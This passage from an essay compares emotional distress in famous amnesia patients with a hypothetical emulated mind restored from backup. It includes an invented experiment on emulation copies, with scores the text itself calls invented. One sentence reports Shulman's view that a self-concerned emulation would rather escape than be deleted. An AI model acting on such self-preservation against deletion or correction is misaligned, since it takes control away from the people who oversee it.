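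But conversation and Deborah's company relieved him too, and like music, they may have helped by distracting him. His long improvement is a bigger problem for the idea. In 2005 he still announced that he had only just become conscious, so the breaks had presumably continued, yet he was cheerful most of the time. Patient 1 in Toulouse found a similar feeling surreal, but there is no record that it caused him agony. A broken sense of continuity may make people vulnerable to terror without causing it on its own.

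The idea also leaves belief as part of the explanation, since Wearing thought he had been dead, and anyone who believed that would be horrified. His case is good evidence that severe distress in amnesia doesn't require understanding the memory loss, but weaker evidence that distress can occur without any belief that something terrible has happened.

### Patients who see nothing wrong

The confabulating man who took Sacks for a customer and a kosher butcher had much the same problem as Wearing. He could not remember who was in front of him or how the conversation had begun. He filled the gap with inventions and believed them, so nothing seemed wrong to him. Sacks thought the man produced them automatically and that they gave him a sense of continuity.

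If this is right, he was untroubled both because he did not know about his amnesia and because he did not experience the gaps it left, and these two reasons are difficult to separate. Wearing also misunderstood his condition, but his explanation did not fill the gaps. A patient's distress may depend less on whether their account of themselves is true than on whether it gives them a past they can live with. However, Sacks describes the confabulation as desperate, though this is his interpretation of what drove it, not something the man said he felt. Sacks reports little else about the man's mood.

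R, the man who called himself "a normal person with a bad memory", also seems untroubled. His family says he is always happy, and happier than before encephalitis destroyed much of his memory. His scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires are normal. He plays down his memory problems and does not realise that he has also lost his sense of smell. The infection damaged the hippocampus, amygdala, insula, anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex on both sides. Of these patients, he best fits the view that the same damage removes both awareness and concern, because he lost most of the brain regions involved in that view and became both less aware and more cheerful.

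E.P., another profoundly amnesic man, reportedly did not know that he had a memory problem. The neuroscientist Larry Squire, who studied him intensively, told Sacks that E.P. had somewhat more extensive medial temporal lobe damage than H.M. and more severe amnesia. Either difference might explain why H.M. knew about his impairment and E.P. did not. Someone who retains slightly more is more likely to learn a fact that people repeat to him for years.

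### Transient global amnesia

Unlike all these patients, people having an attack of transient global amnesia were well a few hours earlier and will usually be well again the next day. They have not had time to get used to the amnesia, move to a better home or learn about it from years of repetition. Yet during the attack they are already anxious and low in mood, without knowing that memory is the problem.

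These attacks also test the idea of broken continuity. Patients repeatedly ask where they are, but Servais and colleagues know of none who reported having just woken up. If that is right, a feeling of awakening can't be what makes them anxious. Their questions are more like the ones H.M. asked the night nurse. Not knowing where one is or how one got there can be frightening even for someone who has no theory about the cause.

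However, the anxiety may have come before the amnesia. In a 2006 study of 142 cases, Peggy Quinette and co-workers found that attacks in women were mainly associated with an emotional upset and a history of anxiety, while attacks in men more often followed physical effort. Suppose a woman argues with her brother and loses her memory an hour later. In hospital she is tense and tearful but does not remember the argument. Doctors may conclude that the amnesia is upsetting her when she is still upset from the argument.

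Researchers could test whether an attack of amnesia itself causes the anxiety by comparing attacks that follow an upset with attacks that follow something emotionally neutral, such as heavy lifting. If patients were equally anxious in both, the attack would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also measure anxiety again after patients' memory recovers, when people who are anxious by temperament should still score high.

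### The cases side by side

| Patient | Awareness of memory loss | Distress | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Knew of it and roughly how it happened | Usually content, sometimes uneasy or apologetic | Hippocampus and amygdala, both sides |
| P.B. | Knew of it | Bitter | Left hippocampus removed, right already damaged |
| H.C. | Knows of it | Cheerful | Hippocampus, both sides, from infancy |
| K.C. | Uncertain | Tranquil | Widespread, including hippocampus and amygdala |
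| Clive Wearing | Knew he was ill but complained of having been unconscious | Agony, then depression, then mostly cheerful | Memory regions, possibly frontal lobes |
| Toulouse patients 1 and 2 | Found the awakenings strange | Puzzled, and one felt lost | Hippocampus and amygdala, both sides |
| Toulouse patient 3 | Did not question the awakenings | Lasting anxiety | Hippocampus and amygdala, both sides |
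| Sacks's confabulating patient | None | None apparent | Not reported |
| R | Partial | Happy | Widespread, including hippocampus, amygdala and anterior cingulate |
| People with transient global amnesia | Know they are ill but not that memory is the problem | Anxious and low in mood | Temporary disturbance of the hippocampus |

Counting the rows would not show how common any combination is, because these people became famous for different reasons. H.M. took part in research for 53 years, and about 100 scientists interviewed or tested him. Researchers would have been much less interested in studying a man who wept or raged through the sessions. Corkin told NOVA that she called him a "pure" amnesic partly because he had no psychiatric symptoms. If researchers prefer pure cases, they will tend to study calm people with amnesia.

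Wearing became known through documentaries and his wife's memoir, largely because his condition was so extreme. The Toulouse doctors wrote about three patients who memorably described a remarkable feeling. A patient who had the same feeling but could not describe it would probably have gone unnoticed. People who know their memory is bad and are moderately unhappy about it are less likely to appear in a case report or a film, even if they are the most common kind of patient.

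## Whether a brain emulation's distress over rollback would depend on knowing of it

In nearly every patient described so far, whatever destroyed the memories may also have changed how well the person could learn of the loss or how much they could care about it. Rolling back an emulation would remove memories and leave the rest of the mind unchanged, which makes it a cleaner case than any patient, though it is still hypothetical. Davy Deng, a doctoral student, points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have the complete wiring diagram of a one-millimetre worm but still have not managed to emulate its brain activity.

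An emulation also has to be conscious before anything can distress it. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) argues that an emulation would be conscious. He imagines tiny machines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with computer parts that do the same job, so that the person behaves the same throughout. He finds it hard to believe that consciousness would vanish when a single neuron was replaced, or fade away while the person insisted that nothing had changed. People who think consciousness has to be biological reject this conclusion. If they are right, no rollback could distress an emulation, even if someone told it about the rollback.

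### What a complete rollback removes

Suppose an employer saves the state of an emulation called Nadia, an accountant, on 1 March. On 20 March she quarrels with a colleague, Tom, and afterwards she tenses up whenever he speaks. On 31 March the employer restores her to the saved state. Nadia loses her memory of the quarrel, her tension around Tom and her dislike of him, because all three depended on changes in her emulated brain. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes a brain's state in terms of the connections between neurons, ion concentrations, receptor densities and similar details. Resetting all of these also resets her feelings, so she returns to the mood she was in on 1 March.

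Nadia's simulated body may matter too. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a view that the brain holds long-term memories and personality, while the rest of the body mainly accounts for hormonal effects and mood swings. If so, a rollback is complete only if it also restores the body. Otherwise Nadia could wake with the memories of 1 March and the stress hormones of 31 March, and feel uneasy without knowing why.

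Partial deletion could leave much more behind. If the employer erased only Nadia's memories of the quarrel, she might still tense up when Tom came in, much as the Iowa patients stayed sad after forgetting the films. Memories could also disappear by accident. Linssen and Koene warn that if researchers miss some connections when reconstructing a brain from scans, the errors could erase or distort memories and look like retrograde amnesia. Such errors might also impair other abilities, so they would be more like brain damage than a rollback.

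| | Complete rollback | Partial deletion | Severe amnesia in a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories of the lost period | Gone | Some or all gone | Mostly gone |
| Mood | As it was at the save | Carries on | Can outlast the memory of its cause |
| Learned fears and dislikes | Gone if learned since the save | May remain | May remain |
| Ability to form new memories | Intact | Intact, if the deletion is precise | Severely impaired |
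| Ability to judge one's own memory | Intact | Intact, if the deletion is precise | Impaired in some patients |

A complete rollback therefore resembles retrograde amnesia for a fixed period, without anterograde amnesia. If someone tells Nadia on Monday that she has lost her memories of March, she will still know this on Friday.

### Why the rollback alone cannot upset her afterwards

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious AI person, Shriya, who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a backup made five months earlier. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, with no sense that time has passed.

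After her rollback, Nadia is in exactly the state she would have been in if her employer had paused her on 1 March. Two emulations that start in the same state and receive the same input will have the same experiences, apart from any randomness in the simulation. So if Nadia would be content on 1 April after a pause, she would also be content after a rollback, given identical surroundings. The rollback can upset her only if some trace of it reaches her from outside.

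But the trace doesn't have to reveal what happened. Tom remembers the quarrel and may be cold to her, and she may be hurt and attribute his coldness to bad manners. Her distress would then result from the rollback, even though she didn't know about it.

### Before, on finding out, and in ignorance

Nadia has lost no memories before the rollback, but she may dread losing the month if she learns on 25 March what her employer is planning. She can't dread the rollback unless she expects it. The rollback then erases the dread along with the rest of the month. She was still afraid for six days, and judging the rollback only by how she felt in April would leave that out. If the employer restores her from a state saved after she heard the plan, she wakes up dreading a rollback that has already happened.

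Someone might tell Nadia about the rollback afterwards, or she might work it out herself. A clock would show her that a month had passed, but she could simply have been paused. To infer a rollback, she needs evidence that she was active during the month, such as an email she sent on 12 March. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects emulations to save recordings of their lives and to want reliable records of how they have been copied. If he is right, rollbacks would be hard to hide. Clive Wearing crossed out earlier diary entries in his own handwriting, but Nadia's judgement is intact, so she could accept the evidence and remember what it meant.

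If she never finds out, she carries on from 1 March, though a month has passed for everyone else. The four views lead to different predictions for the three situations.

| Cause of distress or calm | Before the rollback | On finding out | In ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the loss | Dread, if she knows it is coming | Distress begins, and grows as she sees what the loss means | No distress about the rollback |
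| Mood and self-protection | Most dread if she is already low, though she may insist that it won't matter | Depends on the mood that came back with the saved state, and she may resist the evidence | If her mood is low, she may suspect losses that never happened |
| Shared brain damage | Dread, because nothing has dulled her concern | Distress, for the same reason | Calm about the rollback, but able to worry about anything else |
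| No knowledge needed | Upset only if people already treat her differently | The news adds little, and may help by explaining how others behave | Upset by changes she can't explain, plus leftover feelings after a partial deletion |

The knowledge view and the shared-damage view predict much the same for Nadia, but they differ on why people with amnesia who don't know of their loss are often calm. If brain damage has blunted their concern, their calm is little evidence of how an emulation, which has no damage, would react. While Nadia didn't know of the rollback, she would be no calmer than she was on 1 March. She could learn of it at any moment, and she would then be fully able to be upset.

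Knowing about the rollback might still not upset Nadia for long, since bad news had little effect on the average mood of the healthy volunteers in the disclosure studies. But those volunteers, unlike Nadia, had asked to be told.

### What writers on emulation have said

Most of the literature on restoring emulations from backup is about whether it harms them, not how they would feel about it. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg says that emulations "can have partial deaths that do not seem as bad". His example is an emulation that risks its life, is destroyed, and returns without its memories since the last backup. Death is usually bad, he says, because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends experience and identity. Restoring from a backup avoids most of the second problem. His claim about harm could be true even if the emulation woke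 up horrified.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He suggests that deleting an emulation is at worst like damaging property if other copies exist, because someone can restore it. His underlying concern is losses that nobody can replace. By that standard, unless Nadia's employer archived her state on the 31st before restoring the old one, losing March could be serious, since no other copy of her lived through it. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites a similar argument that creating and deleting branches of a person may be permissible as long as the memories persist, but a rollback without an archive erases them.

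Chalmers asks whether a person would survive uploading. On what he calls the optimistic view, the upload is the same person as the original, while on the pessimistic view, destroying the brain kills the original and the upload is a sort of digital twin. To argue for pessimism, he imagines that scientists upload Dave without harming his brain, which leaves a BioDave and a DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the real Dave, so DigiDave is not, and destroying BioDave would not obviously turn DigiDave into Dave. An optimist can reply that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. Chalmers leans towards optimism but is not settled on it.

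Applied to rollback, the optimistic view implies that Nadia has lost a month. On the pessimistic view, the Nadia of 31 March may have died, and the emulation that wakes on 1 April has lost nothing because she never had that month. Death would be a far worse harm, but the emulation that wakes is in the same state either way, so which view is correct can affect her distress only through what she believes. Someone who thinks of rollback as death has much more to dread. Chalmers says he would hesitate before a destructive upload, although he is inclined to think he would survive it.

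Hanson expects most emulations to be short-lived copies made for a single task, and predicts that they would see the end of such a copy as "a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than as death. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that some people might regard being deleted and replaced with a copy made the night before as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's carousing.

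Hanson and Shulman both describe emulations selected by market competition. An emulation that could not bear to end would not agree to make short-lived copies of itself, so emulations that don't mind ending would tend to do most of the work. Hanson also expects competition to favour people who are not neurotic. Shulman accepts that an emulation concerned mainly for itself would rather escape than be deleted. We can't infer much from either prediction about Nadia, an ordinary person whose employer rolls her back without asking. A short-lived copy's original also still remembers the morning before the copying and usually loses only a few hours, whereas Nadia loses a month that she had expected to keep.

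### A thought experiment with copies

With emulations, researchers could separate the effect of a rollback from the effect of believing in one, because they could start every participant from the same mind. Suppose they make 400 copies of Nadia's saved state from 1 March. They run 200 of these through March and then roll them back, and they leave the other 200 switched off all month.

On 1 April, all 400 copies wake in the same state and go to work, each in her own simulated office. The rolled-back copies return to offices where they spent March and quarrelled with Tom, and the paused copies return to offices where they were absent all month. Everyone can see the date. In each group, the researchers tell half the copies that they lived through March and lost it, and the other half that they were switched off, so half of all the copies hear something false. The researchers then score each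 copy's distress from 0 to 100 over the following week. The averages here are invented.

| | Told of a rollback | Told of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Rolled back | 46 | 22 |
| Only paused | 40 | 18 |

The copies in the bottom right corner have had no rollback and don't believe in one, so their score of 18 is the distress that Nadia would feel anyway after a month's absence. The copies that went through a rollback and know it score 28 points higher. If nobody had told them, they would have scored 22, so the part due to knowing is

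46 − 22 = 24 points, or 24 ÷ 28 = 86% of the extra distress.

Dividing by the full score of 46 would give only 52%, because that figure includes distress that has nothing to do with the rollback.

The false story shows how much belief can do without any loss behind it. It raises the paused copies' distress by 40 − 18 = 22 points. The rollback alone, when nobody mentions it, adds 22 − 18 = 4 points, presumably through Tom's coldness and other traces of March. That leaves

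28 − 22 − 4 = 2 points

that appear only when the rollback is real and the copy believes in it. Perhaps these copies looked through the records and found out what they had missed. Or perhaps some of the paused copies saw through the lie. If 8% of them did, and stayed at 18, the rise among those who believed it would be 22 ÷ 0.92 = 23.9 points, almost the same as among the rolled-back copies. In that case, a true belief would be no more upsetting than a false one.

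Other scores would support other views. If the top row were 44 and 40 and the bottom row 22 and 18, telling the copies would add only 4 points, while the rollback would add 22. Most of the distress would then come from living among the traces of a forgotten month, as predicted by the view that no knowledge is needed. The researchers could test the influence of mood by repeating the experiment with a state saved in a week when Nadia was low, to see whether the same news distressed her more. They could test the shared-damage view by emulating frontal lobe damage in some copies. If those copies could repeat what they had heard about March without being troubled by it, knowing would not be enough to cause distress.

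The 400 copies would give a precise answer only about Nadia, since someone with a different temperament or different beliefs about identity might react quite differently. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of this particular news from the effect of getting any bad news. To separate them, another group could hear equally bad news about something else, such as the loss of their savings.

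### What the emulation learns about the rollback

Rollbacks could differ greatly in how much they erase. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, so a rollback might erase only a few minutes. Schwitzgebel considers cases in which Shriya returns to her 25-year-old self after ten years without a backup, or to the age of five, and thinks the return to age five would be much more like death. The amount of time lost is only a rough guide to distress, though. An emulation might not mind losing a dull year but be heartbroken to learn that she had fallen in love during a lost week. Since she would learn of the love affair from records, she may also grieve less for it than for one she remembers.

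An emulation's distress would also depend on the reason for the rollback. Shriya's backup saved her after an accident, so she might be mostly relieved. Shulman describes a less comforting use, in which workers are replaced with fresh copies of a saved state before their experiences can change their loyalties. An emulation that learned this might be more upset about what her employer thinks she is for than about the missing time. In another of Schwitzgebel's cases, Shriya becomes depressed and kills herself in the hope that a copy from before the depression will do better. The restored Shriya would have to be told about the suicide, which would be frightening even if she had lost only a day.

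Consent might reduce the distress, but Nadia will remember agreeing to the rollback only if she does so before the employer saves her state. If she agrees on 30 March, the rollback erases her memory of agreeing, and in April she has to trust a document she can't remember signing. Schwitzgebel raises the same difficulty about promises, using an example in which Shriya agreed in July to lecture in China and the restored Shriya dreads the idea.

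In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, Hanson points out that copies could agree to the terms of their lives, including when those lives end, before anyone creates them. For *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models debate and draft 40 constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. The drafts included the idea that returning an agent to an earlier self is a harm that requires its consent. But Ricaud and Galushko note that no clause addressed whether consent given before a rollback binds the agent that exists after it. The drafts also aren't evidence of how a rollback would feel, since the models were recombining ideas from human law.

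Nadia could not get used to repeated rollbacks to the same saved state, because the news would be new to her each time, as it is for a patient with amnesia who keeps learning of the same death. If the news adds 24 points of distress for a week, ten rollbacks would mean ten such weeks. She might also hear that this was the tenth, which could be worse than hearing of one. The employer could avoid this repetition by making a new save after she had come to terms with the news. She would then remember the earlier rollbacks, but she would also know to expect more.

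### Hiding a rollback

Suppose Nadia's employer sees the invented scores and decides to tell every rolled-back emulation that it was only switched off, and average distress falls from 46 to 22. If distress were all that mattered, this would be an improvement.

The objection is that the lie may wrong Nadia even if she never feels worse for it. Schwitzgebel gives a parallel case in which a villain deletes Shriya's backup. She never needs it and nobody notices, but he has surely wronged her by putting her at risk. Nadia's employer went further and took a month from her, and because of the lie she can't ask for it to be restored from an archive, keep the promises she made during it, or complain. She also can't refuse the next rollback if she doesn't know about the first. Her calm would then help her employer continue something she might have fought, so it would be perverse to treat that calm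 as proof that she had not been harmed.

There is sometimes still a case for silence. If someone attacked Nadia in March and she chose the rollback to forget it, telling her about the attack would undo much of what she wanted. Silence here respects her own decision, not an employer's decision to keep her quiet. But the Nadia who wakes up on 1 April never chose the rollback, and she may need to know that her attacker is still at large.

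It would be better to ask Nadia before each save what she would want to hear after a rollback, since she will remember her answer. Asking her on waking whether she wants to know would reveal that something had happened. She can't foresee everything she might lose, so her answer could be general, for example that she always wants to be told of a rollback but wants the details only if she asks. The employer would also have less to conceal, and Nadia would be less likely to learn from an old email that she had been rolled back and lied to about it.
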